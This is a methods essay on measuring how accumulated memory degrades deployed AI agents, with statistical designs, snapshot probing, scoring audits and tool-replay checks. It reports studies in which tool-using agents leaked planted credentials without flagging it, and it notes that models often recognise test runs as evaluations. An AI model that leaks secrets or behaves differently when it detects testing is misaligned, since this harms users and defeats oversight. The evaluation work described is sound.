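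Agents can have cohort effects of this kind. After the change to the default setting in GitHub's server, an agent with an old note about the call could go wrong, while an agent that started a week later would have no such note. The change affected agents differently depending on what they had stored, and the difference could last for months. An additive model would describe this badly because it gives each start date an effect that stays constant with age.

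But the interaction model does not recover the missing slope. Since $c = p - a$, the failures in the running example can be written as

$$5 + 1.0a + 0.4c = 5 + 0.6a + 0.4p$$

This has no interaction, so the model would report an age slope of 0.6, a period slope of 0.4 and no cohort effect. It gets a unique answer by counting any steady difference between cohorts as part of the age and period effects. Luo and Hodges concede that their model appears to favour those two effects, but argue that this better matches what sociologists mean by a cohort. This definition could mislead an operator. If later agents started with worse handbooks and the true age slope was 1.0, clearing 20 weeks of memory would lower failures by 20 points, not the 12 that the model implies.

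Steady cohort differences also make more sense for agents than for people. An operator can give one agent a worse handbook than another, which may raise its failure rate by the same amount at every age, without any event that affects young and old agents differently. Adding interactions to the additive effects doesn't solve the problem, because interactions leave even more undetermined, as Okubo notes.

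Ryder called separating the three effects "a question without an answer" and did not try to do it. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, develop his alternative, which describes how each cohort changes over its life and how successive cohorts differ. In the example, an operator would report that failures rise by 1.0 point a week within each agent, and that agents deployed a week later have failure rates 0.4 points higher at the same age. Both figures are correct under all the solutions, but the operator cannot use either to predict the effect of clearing the memory.

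The objection that age cannot vary on its own is weaker for agents than for people. An operator cannot change how long an agent has been running, but can load an old memory snapshot into it today and keep the handbook, model and requests the same. This changes the accumulated state, the cause for which age was a proxy, without changing the date or the agent's start date.

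## Assumptions and staggered starts that make the division possible

Without old snapshots to load, an operator can still divide a decline between an agent's age and the date, but only by supplying a fact that the logs do not contain. In the running example, the age and period slopes add up to 1.0 point of failures a week, and the period and cohort slopes to 0.4. Setting any one of the three slopes therefore determines the other two, and limiting one to a range limits the others.

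### Bounds from the signs of the slopes

Operators often know the direction of a trend without knowing its size. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) shows how to use that knowledge to bound each slope. If none of the three slopes is negative, the age slope must be between 0.6 and 1.0, because it equals both 0.6 plus the cohort slope and 1.0 minus the period slope. Clearing 20 weeks of memory would then lower the failure rate by 12 to 20 points.

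The assumption about age adds nothing here, because the other two already keep the age slope above zero. Other combinations of signs give other ranges:

| Assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Failures prevented by clearing 20 weeks of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period and cohort slopes not negative | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 12 to 20 points |
| Age slope not negative, cohort slope not positive | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 | −0.6 to 0 | 0 to 12 points |
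| Age and period slopes not negative | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0 to 20 points |

The first two rows overlap only at 0.6, and they differ mainly in whether later agents start out worse or better than earlier ones. A team that keeps improving its handbook belongs in the second row, where memory may be harmless. With a single agent, if we assume that neither the age slope nor the period slope is negative, the age slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1.0.

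The logs can rule out some assumptions. For example, the age and period slopes cannot both be negative if they add up to 1.0. But fitting the logs does not confirm that the assumed signs are correct. Fosse and Winship stress that the bounds are only as reliable as the theory behind them.

Bends in the data can narrow the range further. In an analysis of American prostate cancer diagnoses, Fosse and Winship assumed that the risk never falls between the ages of 40 and 85. Given the bends in the age curve, the age slope then had to be at least 8.1 on their scale. The age and period slopes added up to 7.3, so the period slope had to be negative. The same assumption implied that the cohort slope was positive.

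Zhang and Ma used bounds to check their multilevel model of who does not use the internet. They assumed that non-use rises with age, falls over time and is lower among people born later, and cited earlier research for each assumption. They grouped ages and dates into two-year steps and left out survey years that did not fit. They then found the largest and smallest slopes that met all three assumptions, and added the curvature from the data to get an upper and a lower curve for each effect.

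In one survey, the bounded age curve dipped slightly in midlife and then rose. In another, it rose almost throughout, with wide bounds at the youngest and oldest ages. Zhang and Ma conclude that the bounds support their findings on age and period, but they had assumed a rising age trend and a falling period trend, which weakens that support. The peak in exclusion among people born in the early to mid-1950s is better evidence, since none of the three assumptions implies it.

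Assuming that failures never fall with age is risky for agents. In the earlier case, memory changes the failure rate by $-2a + 0.05a^2$ points, so at 20 weeks it prevents 20 points of failures. An operator who assumes failures never fall has to add about 2 points a week to this curve, which leaves $0.05a^2$. They would conclude that clearing the memory at 20 weeks prevents at least 20 points of failures, when it would actually add 20 points.

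An operator could instead assume that failures first fall and then rise. Fosse and Winship assumed that homicide arrests rise with age, peak at 20 to 24, and then fall, because research on crime supports that pattern. Operators have no such research, and in the puzzle experiments the turning point ranged from step 32 to step 128, depending on the model.

### Identical agents that start on different dates

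If the cohort slope is zero, the age slope is 0.6 and the period slope is 0.4. For people, a zero cohort slope is an assumption about history, because demographers cannot create identical people in different years. But a software operator can start identical copies of one build, with the same model, prompts, tools and starting memory, on different dates. If the operator also assigns users to the copies at random, early and late copies differ only by chance.

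Comparing such agents on the same day isolates the age effect. In week 20 of the example, an agent that started in week 0 fails on 25% of its requests and a new one on 13%. Both face the same week's requests, tools and outside world, so the 12-point difference comes from the older agent's 20 weeks in service. New agents failed on 5% of requests in week 0, so the date accounts for the other 8 points of the older agent's 20-point rise.

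Unlike sign bounds, this design also reveals the shape of the age effect. If memory helps until week 20 and then becomes less useful, comparing agents of different ages on the same day will show the turning point, as long as the fleet includes ages on both sides of it. The age effect still includes everything that changes with time in service, including users asking for more as they learn what their agent can do.

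The design fails if the build changes between starts. Suppose each week's new agents get a slightly better handbook, which lowers their failures by 0.2 points. The same-day comparison still gives 0.6, but the true age slope is 0.4. A change that reaches every agent on the same day distorts the comparison less, because it counts as a period effect. However, older agents may still have notes that a previous model wrote.

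Differences between customers can cause the same error. The oldest agents serve the earliest customers, so if those customers bring harder work, the difficulty will look like an effect of the agents' age. To prevent this, the operator can select all the customers from one pool at the beginning and assign their start dates at random. Customers with later dates keep their existing service until then. This is slower than giving each new agent whichever customers have just signed up.

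Retiring agents that fail too often makes the effect of memory look smaller. Suppose ten agents started in week 0, and by week 20 five fail on 15% of requests and five on 35%. The average is 25%, as before. If the operator retires the worse five, the remaining agents average 15%, only 2 points above new agents, and the age slope appears to be 0.1 points per week. The operator should therefore keep retired agents in the comparison, for example by still running them on a small random share of requests without sending their answers to users.

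A shared memory store would also spoil the comparison, because new agents would start with everything the old ones had accumulated.

The operator can use the logs to partly check whether the agents were equivalent. The operator can detect an uneven change across start dates, such as all agents from week 8 onwards being 3 points worse than earlier ones at the same age. The logs would not reveal a change of the same size from each start date to the next, which is why the lottery and the fixed build matter.

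### Measuring exposure instead of age

Another approach measures an agent's exposure by how much it has stored instead of by its age in weeks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used the number of past interactions for office assistants and, for tool-using agents, the length of their memory in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Two agents that started on the same day can have very different exposures. The date and start date therefore do not fully determine exposure, so a regression can estimate the separate effects of all three.

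Suppose two agents start in week 0 and fail at these rates:

| | Tasks per week | Tasks by week 20 | Failures in week 0 | Failures in week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet agent | 20 | 400 | 5% | 17% |
| Busy agent | 100 | 2,000 | 5% | 25% |

The busy agent's failure rate rose 8 points more than the quiet agent's, over 1,600 more tasks. If memory explains this difference, it adds 0.5 points per 100 tasks. Memory would then account for 2 points of the quiet agent's 12-point rise and 10 points of the busy agent's 20-point rise, and the date would account for the remaining 10 points in each.

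But the busy agent may be busy because its customers are growing, and growing customers may bring harder work. If harder requests raised its failure rate by 8 points more than the quiet agent's, the logs would look the same even if memory were harmless. Comparing the two agents at launch would not reveal this, because both failed on 5% of requests then. The operator can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which agents get heavy traffic and drawing every agent's requests from the same pool.

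The measure also has to capture everything that ageing does. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) examines a method that identifies the effects of age, period and cohort through measured intermediate causes. Its estimates are consistent if those causes include every step between one of the three time variables and the outcome. A count of tasks is unlikely to cover every step. An agent that sits idle for ten weeks processes nothing, but the prices and addresses in its notes may go out of date. The regression would attribute the resulting failures to something other than exposure.

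The right measure of exposure depends on the system, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results show. As interactions accumulated, the share of test requests on which memory caused a violation rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search widely through old records, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a short-term memory that favours recent material. The number of interactions is therefore a poor measure of exposure for the short-term design, which makes little use of older interactions.

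The order of the interactions also matters. When the researchers shuffled them completely, keeping their number and content the same, the upward trend remained in several designs, but violations fell substantially in one that organises its memory as a tree.

Memory length affected the tool-using agents even when the content was unrelated to the task. Each test included a fixed note about a workflow that could expose passwords, and the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations. Violations rose with length in all seven combinations of model and platform. But GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other, so an estimate per thousand tokens from one platform would not apply to the other.

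Failure can also lengthen an agent's memory. An agent that retries a failed task may write a note about each attempt, so agents with difficult work will have longer memories even if those memories do no harm. The number of requests received is a safer measure, provided users do not resend failed ones.

### Constraints without a subject-matter reason

Some methods give a single answer without asking the operator for any fact about the agents. The best known is the intrinsic estimator, which became popular in sociology and demography. It gives every age, date and start date its own coefficient. All the sets of coefficients that fit best then lie on a line:

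$$b(s) = \hat{b} + s\,v$$

Here $\hat{b}$ is any one solution, and $v$ is the combination of straight-line trends that cancels out in every prediction. The estimator sets $s$ so that $b(s)$ is perpendicular to $v$, which also makes $b(s)$ the point on the line closest to zero. The rationale is that $v$ should not influence the estimates, because it depends only on the numbers of ages and dates in the table and not on any outcome.

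Jiménez González, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis*, list unbiasedness and consistency among its advantages. These properties concern the point closest to zero, but the true slopes may lie elsewhere on the line. Jiménez González and colleagues also report the criticism that the results depend on the number of categories, the choice of reference category and the bends in the data.

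The running example shows how large this dependence can be. With ten ages and ten dates, the intrinsic estimator gives an age slope of 0.58, about the same as ridge regression. If each agent instead runs for only three weeks and the logs cover 30 weeks, the estimated slope is 0.78, even though the agents' memory and the pattern of failures are exactly the same.

The result also depends on how the analyst codes the categories. The 0.58 comes from the usual coding, in which each set of effects adds up to zero. Another common coding measures the effects in each set from the set's first category, and the intercept then counts towards the distance from zero. Under this coding, with ten ages and ten dates, the same rule gives an age slope of 0.60 if the operator enters failure rates, but 0.27 if they enter the same data as success rates.

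*The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (2016) cites earlier work by O'Brien and Luo showing that the estimator's constraint is essentially arbitrary. Fosse and Winship (2018) point out that it is one of a larger family of estimators that can give radically different answers. Its defenders claim less for it than some users do. Yang and Land (2013) deny ever presenting it as a "magic bullet" and say that any model with all three factors suits only certain circumstances. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2021) discuss it alongside ridge regression and principal components regression, which also choose among solutions by a mathematical rule.

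An older approach, which looks more modest, is to set two neighbouring categories equal. Jiménez González and colleagues do something similar in their study of falling birth rates in Puerto Rico, where they hold the effects of two adjacent birth cohorts close to zero because complete fertility records exist for both. With agents, this constraint can greatly magnify a small chance difference. Suppose the agents from weeks 9 and 10 have the same build, but the week 10 agent happens to get easier customers and fails 1 percentage point less often. Setting the two equal forces a cohort slope of about 1.0 to offset that difference, and the age slope becomes about 1.6. By that estimate, clearing 20 weeks of memory would reduce the failure rate by 32 percentage points, more than the agent's entire failure rate of 25%.

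Gelman would rather have a framework for imposing sensible constraints than a single automatic procedure. Luo and Hodges showed that treating start dates as random effects forces the cohort slope to zero. That constraint is correct for a fleet of identical agents with staggered random starts and randomly assigned users, so the operator can use an ordinary multilevel model.

### A design for a fleet

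Two start dates are enough to measure one difference between old and new agents, but not to show a turning point. Six are better, for example weeks 0, 3, 7, 12, 16 and 20, with ten agents starting in each. The gaps should be uneven, so that monthly patterns in the requests do not line up with routines that follow an agent's age.

The number of agents matters more than the number of requests. Suppose failure rates among agents of the same age have a standard deviation of about 5 points because the agents have different users and notes. If each agent handles 200 requests in week 20 and about 20% fail, the difference in failure rate between the ten oldest and ten newest agents has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Ten times as many requests per agent would reduce this only to 2.3, whereas twice as many agents would reduce it to 1.8.

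Every agent should start with the same handbook, prompts, tools, memory settings and dated model version, and the operator should apply any later change to the whole fleet on the same day. This can be burdensome, because an operator that improves the handbook in week 10 must either give the new version to the older agents too or keep starting new agents with the old one. The operator should also assign users to agents at random, keep the agents' memories separate, and decide before starting the first agent how to count agents that leave service.

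The main result to report is the difference between agents of each age and new agents on the same day. In the example, week 20 would look like this:

| Age in weeks | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 13.0% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 20.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Difference from new agents (points) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 12.0 |

The operator should repeat the comparison on several dates. If agents about 12 weeks old are 7 points worse than new ones in week 12 but 15 points worse in week 24, their memory has become more harmful for the newer requests, and a single age slope would hide this. It also helps to report how new agents' failures change from one start date to the next. In the example they rise by 8 points in 20 weeks. The operator should check this rise against the version records before attributing it to input drift.

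## Testing saved memory states with a fixed set of requests

Running a fleet of identical agents is expensive, but an operator with one agent can make a similar comparison using saved copies of its memory. The operator loads memory snapshots of different ages into the agent on the same day and gives each the same requests. The date, model and tools are the same for every snapshot, so any consistent difference in the results comes from what the agent had stored. Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed their main experiment this way because violations in the Enron mailbox had risen even without memory.

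### The protocol

1. Save the agent's memory after its first $n$ interactions, or rebuild it by clearing the memory and replaying those interactions.
2. Load this snapshot in read-only mode, so that the agent can consult it but cannot add to it.
3. Run a fixed set of requests, the probes.
4. Run each probe again with an empty memory and the same model and settings.
5. Repeat for other values of $n$ and plot the difference between the two sets of runs against $n$.

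Al-Tawaha and colleagues measure harm with what they call a memory-induced violation. A probe counts as one if three conditions hold:

- A language model acting as judge finds the reply with memory unsafe.
- The judge finds the reply with empty memory safe.
- The unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved from memory.

For example, a student asked a university registrar's assistant whether a course in spring 2024 would still let them graduate that May. The assistant replied that the student needed 29 more credits after spring 2024. That number came from a stored message about spring 2023.

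The violation rate for a snapshot is

$$q(n) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} U(x, n)$$

where $T$ is the set of probes and $U(x, n)$ is 1 for a memory-induced violation and 0 otherwise.

This rate ignores probes on which memory prevents a violation, so it can be higher than the accumulation effect. If memory causes violations on 6 of 40 probes and prevents them on 6 others, $q$ is 15% but the accumulation effect is zero. An operator deciding whether to clear the memory needs both counts.

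The third condition also excludes indirect harm, such as mistakes the agent makes because its prompt has become longer. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and found 177 unsafe replies with memory and 83 without, a difference of 94. The annotator counted only 81 memory-induced violations. So in at least 13 pairs, only the reply with memory was unsafe, but the annotator did not trace the problem to a stored item. Some of these may be chance differences between two runs.

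### What the probes showed

The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. They ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions. The earlier figures, 30% to 50% for designs that search widely and 10% to 20% for short-term memory, come from the synthetic streams. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but the designs ranked in the same order.

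Fully shuffling the interactions lowered the rate for the tree-shaped memory but left an upward trend in several designs. Shuffling them in blocks of 50 largely preserved the trend. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the accumulated content is the main cause and its order a secondary one. However, shuffling the same interactions does not separate the amount of content from its kind. If later interactions happened to resemble the probes more, larger snapshots would do worse in any order.

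Their experiment on tool-using agents better separates the effect of the amount of text in memory from the effect of its kind, because the added text was unrelated to the probes. They ran 20 probes at four memory lengths, from 0 to 20,000 added tokens. Every memory also held the note about a risky workflow, so the memory in the zero condition contained only that note. The researchers planted unique strings in the credential files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's reply, a file it wrote or the log of tool calls. Violations increased with memory length, most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

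Al-Tawaha and colleagues link the differences between memory designs to how widely a design searches and how often it returns summaries instead of original text. The evidence for wide search is stronger than the evidence for summaries, because one design with a large increase returns only original text. Another design, which they cite as an example of frequent summaries, scores just 0.15 out of 1 on their own scale for how often a design returns them.

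The researchers also built a monitor that inspects retrieved text before the agent replies, because harmful text can't do damage until it reaches the agent. The monitor caught 97% of violations on the medical stream and 98% on the registrar stream. Its F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.57 imply that about half of its alarms were false.

### What 20 or 40 probes can establish

With so few probes, a single rate is imprecise:

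| Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3 to 30% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15 to 52% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 to 9% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 7 to 29% |
| 16 of 40 | 40% | 26 to 55% |

These intervals describe how the agent would perform on similar requests in general, so they require randomly chosen probes. Repeating each probe reduces noise from variation in the model's responses but doesn't make 40 requests representative of thousands.

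Forty probes are enough to distinguish a memory design with a rate of 40% from one with 15%, but twenty are too few to show that GPT-5.4 behaves differently on the two platforms, where its rates were 10% and 30%. That is a difference of four probes. Even if only four probes gave different results on the two platforms, all in the same direction, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The evidence that length has an effect is better, because the rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. If length had no effect and each combination were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise only once in 128 times. However, the combinations shared the same probes and the same added text, so they are not seven independent tests.

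Comparing snapshots probe by probe gets more information from a small set than comparing totals. Suppose violations rise from 4 of 40 probes to 10. If six probes newly fail and none recovers, the two-sided p-value is 3%. If eight newly fail and two recover, the total rises by the same amount, but the p-value is 11%. An operator who keeps only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

Small effects take many more probes to detect. If memory breaks 9% of probes and fixes 4%, the net loss is 5 percentage points, and the operator needs about 400 probes for an 80% chance of detecting it.

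### Choosing the probes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a random set of ordinary requests and a harder set of requests on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot. A hard set reveals differences with fewer runs, but its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 random requests fail in a pilot, and 40 of those 100 fail again in the main test. The hard set's failure rate is 40%, but those 40 failures are 4% of the original 1,000 requests. The overall failure rate would also include any failures among the other 900.

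Choosing probes from a pilot can also create a false trend. Suppose every snapshot causes failures on 10% of requests, but which requests fail varies between snapshots. If the operator picks probes that failed with the largest snapshot, those probes will fail often on that snapshot and only about 10% of the time on smaller ones. The plot will then rise even though larger memories are no more harmful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report the same upward trend, at lower rates, on their random set, so probe selection is unlikely to explain their results.

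Measured accuracy also depends on the form of the probe. When Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks such as drafting an email, accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. Unclear wording does not explain most of the gap, because they kept a task only if a model given the relevant conversations could supply the right fact.

In systems that search their memory, the extra errors came from the search, because a task doesn't spell out what to look for. In systems that put the whole memory in the prompt, the fact was more often still there, but the model missed it while drafting. For most of the systems that search, the gap also grew as the history got longer. Direct questions can therefore understate both how often an agent fails and how fast it declines.

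Probes become less relevant as traffic changes. A set from launch contains no refund requests if customers only started asking for refunds later. Suppose the current memory lowers success by 2 points on the launch probes and by 12 points on refunds, which now make up 30% of requests. The effect on current traffic is

$$0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times (-12) = -5.0 \text{ points}$$

The operator can add a random sample of recent requests every few months and run it on the old snapshots as well as the new ones. The operator should also keep using the original probes and report the results for each set separately. If harder probes replaced the original ones all at once, the drop in the score would look like damage from memory.

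Some correct answers also depend on the date. If the user has changed nutritionists, a snapshot from before the change cannot contain the new nutritionist's name. Zhu and colleagues score each answer against the latest value the user had given when the snapshot was taken, which tests how well the memory retains what the user said. An operator who wants to know how useful an old snapshot would be today should score it against today's answers instead.

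### Keeping the test from changing the agent

If the agent could save its probe runs, 40 probes for every 200 interactions would soon make up a sixth of everything it had processed. After 20 rounds, its memory could hold 20 copies of each probe along with its earlier answers. The agent might then score better on the probes because it remembered them, or keep repeating a mistake from its saved answers.

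Disabling writes may not keep a saved memory state unchanged, because some memory systems change even when the agent only searches them. MemoryOS is one of these, so Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on a copy.

Tools can also carry state over from one run to the next. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a method for checking whether a tool still behaves as it did when the operator approved it. One test tool adds 1 to a counter on every call and returns the total. When the researchers reused one session, the tool's answers failed to match its earlier ones in all 30 trials. When they used a fresh copy for each round of calls, the answers matched every time. Probes that send email or edit records likewise need a sandbox that the operator resets before each run.

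Saving a snapshot of the agent's memory is safer than rebuilding the memory later. A rebuild passes old interactions through whichever model now writes the memory, and Zhu and colleagues found that a different model can lose facts the original kept. An operator who has no snapshot should use the original model version if it is still available. Rebuilding the memory several times is also worthwhile, since the model may write different notes each time.

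### Errors in the scoring

Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that their judge agreed with the human annotator on about 91% of the 855 pairs. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the annotator found memory-induced violations in only 81 pairs, so a judge that never reported any would have agreed on 90.5%. Their judge flagged all 81 but also wrongly flagged 80 others, which raised the measured rate from 9.5% to 18.8%. About 70% of its flags on the registrar stream were false.

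In one false alarm, a pharmacy's message mentioned a patient called Michael Thompson, and the agent's reply repeated the name. The judge labeled this a leak from memory, although the name was in the request.

The researchers argue that such errors do not depend on how much the agent has stored, so they raise the whole curve without creating an upward trend. That is plausible where the judge is too strict about routine work, but less convincing for the 26 cases in which the judge mistook a user's own data for someone else's, because a fuller memory is more likely to contain that data. The audit breaks the errors down by dataset and type but not by memory length. An operator can check whether errors increase with memory length by having a person label a sample of replies from both the smallest and the largest snapshot. The credential test needs no judge and also shows a rise, which supports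 the trend for tool-using agents.

When a probe has a definite answer, a simple rule can score it more reliably. The rule Zhu and colleagues used wrongly rejected 0.26% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%. Faulty probes were a bigger problem. A language model reviewed 2,667 of the probes and flagged 3.7% as ambiguous, badly worded or otherwise faulty.

### Using the empty-memory runs as an anchor

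An agent with an empty memory should get about the same score on the same probes every day. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the model, harness, tools, outside world or scorer must have changed, because the agent has no accumulated memory and the probes are fixed. These daily runs therefore provide a baseline for the other measurements.

Suppose an operator tests the agent with 400 probes and gets these success rates:

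| Week | Empty memory | Current memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 88% | +4 points |
| 12 | 84% | 85% | +1 point |
| 20 | 76% | 77% | +1 point |
| 28 | 76% | 70% | −6 points |

Between weeks 12 and 20, the anchor and success with the current memory both fall by 8 points, so memory did not cause that decline. Between weeks 20 and 28, the anchor stays at 76% while success with the current memory falls by another 7 points because of memory.

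The subtraction is valid only if whatever changed before week 20 affected both kinds of run equally. A new model might rely more on its notes, which would change the effect of the same memory. To check, the operator can load the week-12 snapshot in week 20 and see whether it still beats an empty memory by 1 point.

A daily anchor can be smaller if the operator averages its scores over time. With 40 probes and a success rate of 80%, one day's score has a standard error of up to 6 points. The difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of up to 3.4 points, so the operator can notice a drop of 10 points but not one of 3.

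Once the anchor has moved, the operator can narrow down the cause. The scorer is the easiest to check, by rescoring a set of replies saved at launch. Because the replies are the same, a consistent shift in their scores means the scorer has changed. If people also labelled those replies at launch, the operator can see whether the scorer has become more or less accurate.

### Replaying tool calls

The operator can check the tools by repeating recorded calls and comparing the answers. Chen and colleagues did this for 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, replaying the calls eleven times over 77 days. They first made each call three times to measure how much the answers normally varied. After one day, 12 tools gave different answers, but only four had changed by more than their normal variation, excluding two affected by a fault in the test setup.

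The outputs of seven tools changed over the study even though the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Three of the tools report the weather, which varies. A fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers moved steadily further from the originals until they reached the maximum distance on day 55. The other three returned error messages in a different form when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers, because the version of a library the servers depended on was not fixed.

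On day 69, another tool seemed to change. It lists the directories that a file server may access, and a second directory had appeared in the list. The server itself had not changed, but a rename on the test computer had left a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, and the server now listed the link's target as well. Chen and colleagues excluded this tool and the two affected by the faulty setup, so they counted seven changed tools instead of ten. An operator should therefore log changes to the machine that runs the probes, and can rerun a probe on another machine if its result looks suspicious.

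Replays can miss real changes too. When the researchers applied one of their automatic decision rules to the final replay, it caught only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded call each, too few for the rule ever to reject them.

More calls do not help if none of them reaches the part that changed. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced a tool that calculates the determinant of a stored matrix with a tampered copy. Every test call named a matrix that did not exist, so the real tool and the copy returned the same error. Likewise, if no memory probe leads the agent to a harmful note, the test will never show the damage.

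### Changes that an anchor can miss

If the scorer and tools pass these checks, the main remaining possible causes are the model and the harness. The operator can distinguish between them by sending some probes through the product and others directly to the model through the provider's API. In the Claude Code episode of spring 2026, Anthropic found that all three faults were in its products and that the API was unaffected. Scores from an anchor that used only the API would have stayed level while users' results got worse. If an operator had sent probes by both routes, a drop in the product's scores alone would have pointed to the harness.

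The anchor also has to test the agent in the situations that real users create. Probes that always open a new session would have missed the bug in idle sessions. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds from the public. Even when they tested public builds, an unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. An operator should test the version that customers use and include some probes that resume an idle session.

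A narrow set of test requests can miss a fault that affects everyone. Anthropic tested the instruction to limit reply length for several weeks and found no decline. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both models. If a fault causes 8% of tasks to start failing and 5% to start passing, the operator needs about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point loss.

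Scoring only the final result can also hide problems. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation of an earlier episode, in 2025, when its tests also failed to show the decline that users had noticed. One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Counting failed tool calls and retries during each probe would reveal such mistakes even when the agent eventually succeeds.

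Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults in the 2026 episode. An operator can turn each such example into a probe, but should keep these probes separate from the random set, because people mostly report requests that went wrong.

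## Running current requests with and without the accumulated memory

Fixed probes measure how memory affects a chosen set of requests, which may no longer resemble what customers ask. An operator can instead copy recent live requests into a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent and its tools, and run each request twice, once with the current memory and once with a reference memory. Both runs get the same request, so a change in the requests cannot explain a difference between the runs.

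1. Draw a random sample of recent requests, including ones the agent handled well.
2. For each request, load the memory as it stood just before the request arrived, since a later copy may contain the answer.
3. Run the request, score the result and restore the sandbox.
4. Run the request again with the reference memory, such as the launch snapshot, and the same model, tools and scorer.
5. Record whether both runs succeeded, both failed, or only one succeeded.

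OpenAI uses a similar procedure to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An operator testing memory instead uses the same model throughout and changes only the memory.

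Real requests also look less like a test, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognise one. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional test sets as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

### Crossing old and new requests with old and new memory

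Paired runs on recent requests measure what the memory does to the agent's work today. To divide the whole decline since launch, the operator also runs a sample of launch requests with both memories. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Launch memory | Current memory | Cost of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old requests | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| New requests | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Cost of new requests | 10 points | 16 points | |

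The logs contain only the 90% and the 68%, a fall of 22 points. The other two combinations never occurred in service, so reweighting the logs could not supply them. The operator should run all four on the same day, because the logged 90% came from the model and tools in use at launch, which may have since changed.

The accumulated memory lowers performance by 6 points on the old requests and by 12 on the new ones, so the interaction is 6 points. The 22-point fall therefore consists of 6 points from the memory alone, 10 from the change in requests alone, and 6 that appear only when both have changed.

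If a report needs a single figure for each cause, the operator can average over the two orders in which the causes could have changed, as Zhang and colleagues do in *Why did the Model Fail?*:

$$\text{memory} = \frac{6 + 12}{2} = 9, \qquad \text{requests} = \frac{10 + 16}{2} = 13$$

This gives each cause half of the interaction. The two figures add up to 22, but neither predicts the effect of any action the operator might take. Restoring the launch memory today would raise success by 12 points, and would have raised it by 6 if the requests had stayed the same.

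### What the interaction means

A stored fact may do harm only because the world has changed since the agent stored it. Suppose the agent noted in its second month that customers should return damaged goods to a warehouse in Leeds, and the company moved its returns to Hull in the fifth. An agent with the note handles the old requests correctly but directs new parcels to the wrong city, while an agent with the launch memory looks up the correct address. Because the failure requires both the note and the move, the data cannot show how much of it is due to each.

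The crossing shows this as an interaction only if the old requests run against the company's records from launch. If they run against today's records, the note is wrong for them too, and the harm appears as an effect of memory in both rows. The operator should therefore state which version of the records each row used. If the old requests use the launch records, the measured effect of new requests also includes the effect of changes in the world.

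The same thing can happen when only the requests have changed. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from database queries. An agent asked for people "at least 18" mistakenly uses the condition "age > 18", and learns to write "age >= 18" instead. That correction is right for every later "at least" request, but it causes an error when someone asks for people strictly above 18.

However, an interaction in percentage points does not prove that any particular note has become harmful. In the table, the current memory raises the failure rate from 10% to 16% on old requests and from 20% to 32% on new ones. Both rates rise by a factor of 1.6, so there is no interaction when they are compared as ratios. A memory that makes the agent slightly careless on every request could produce these numbers, because carelessness causes more failures when requests are harder. To tell whether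 particular notes or general carelessness is responsible, the operator has to read the new requests that failed only with the current memory. If most of them involve the same few notes, such as the Leeds address, correcting those notes may be enough.

### How often chance looks like memory damage

Reading those failures can mislead, because an agent may fail a request on one run and complete it on the next. Suppose every request has a 90% chance of success with either memory. The reference run then succeeds and the current-memory run fails in

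$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$$

of pairs, although the memory does nothing. Another 9% of pairs appear to show that memory helped.

Rerunning only failed requests makes this much worse. An operator might take 100 live requests that failed last week and rerun them with the launch memory. Under the same assumption, about 90 would succeed, and the accumulated memory would seem to have caused nearly all the failures. But rerunning them with the current memory would also give about 90 successes. The random sample in the first step of the protocol prevents this mistake.

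Real requests vary in difficulty. If 90% of them always succeeded and the rest always failed, two runs of the same request would never disagree by chance. The operator therefore has to measure the rate of chance disagreement by running the same requests twice with the same memory.

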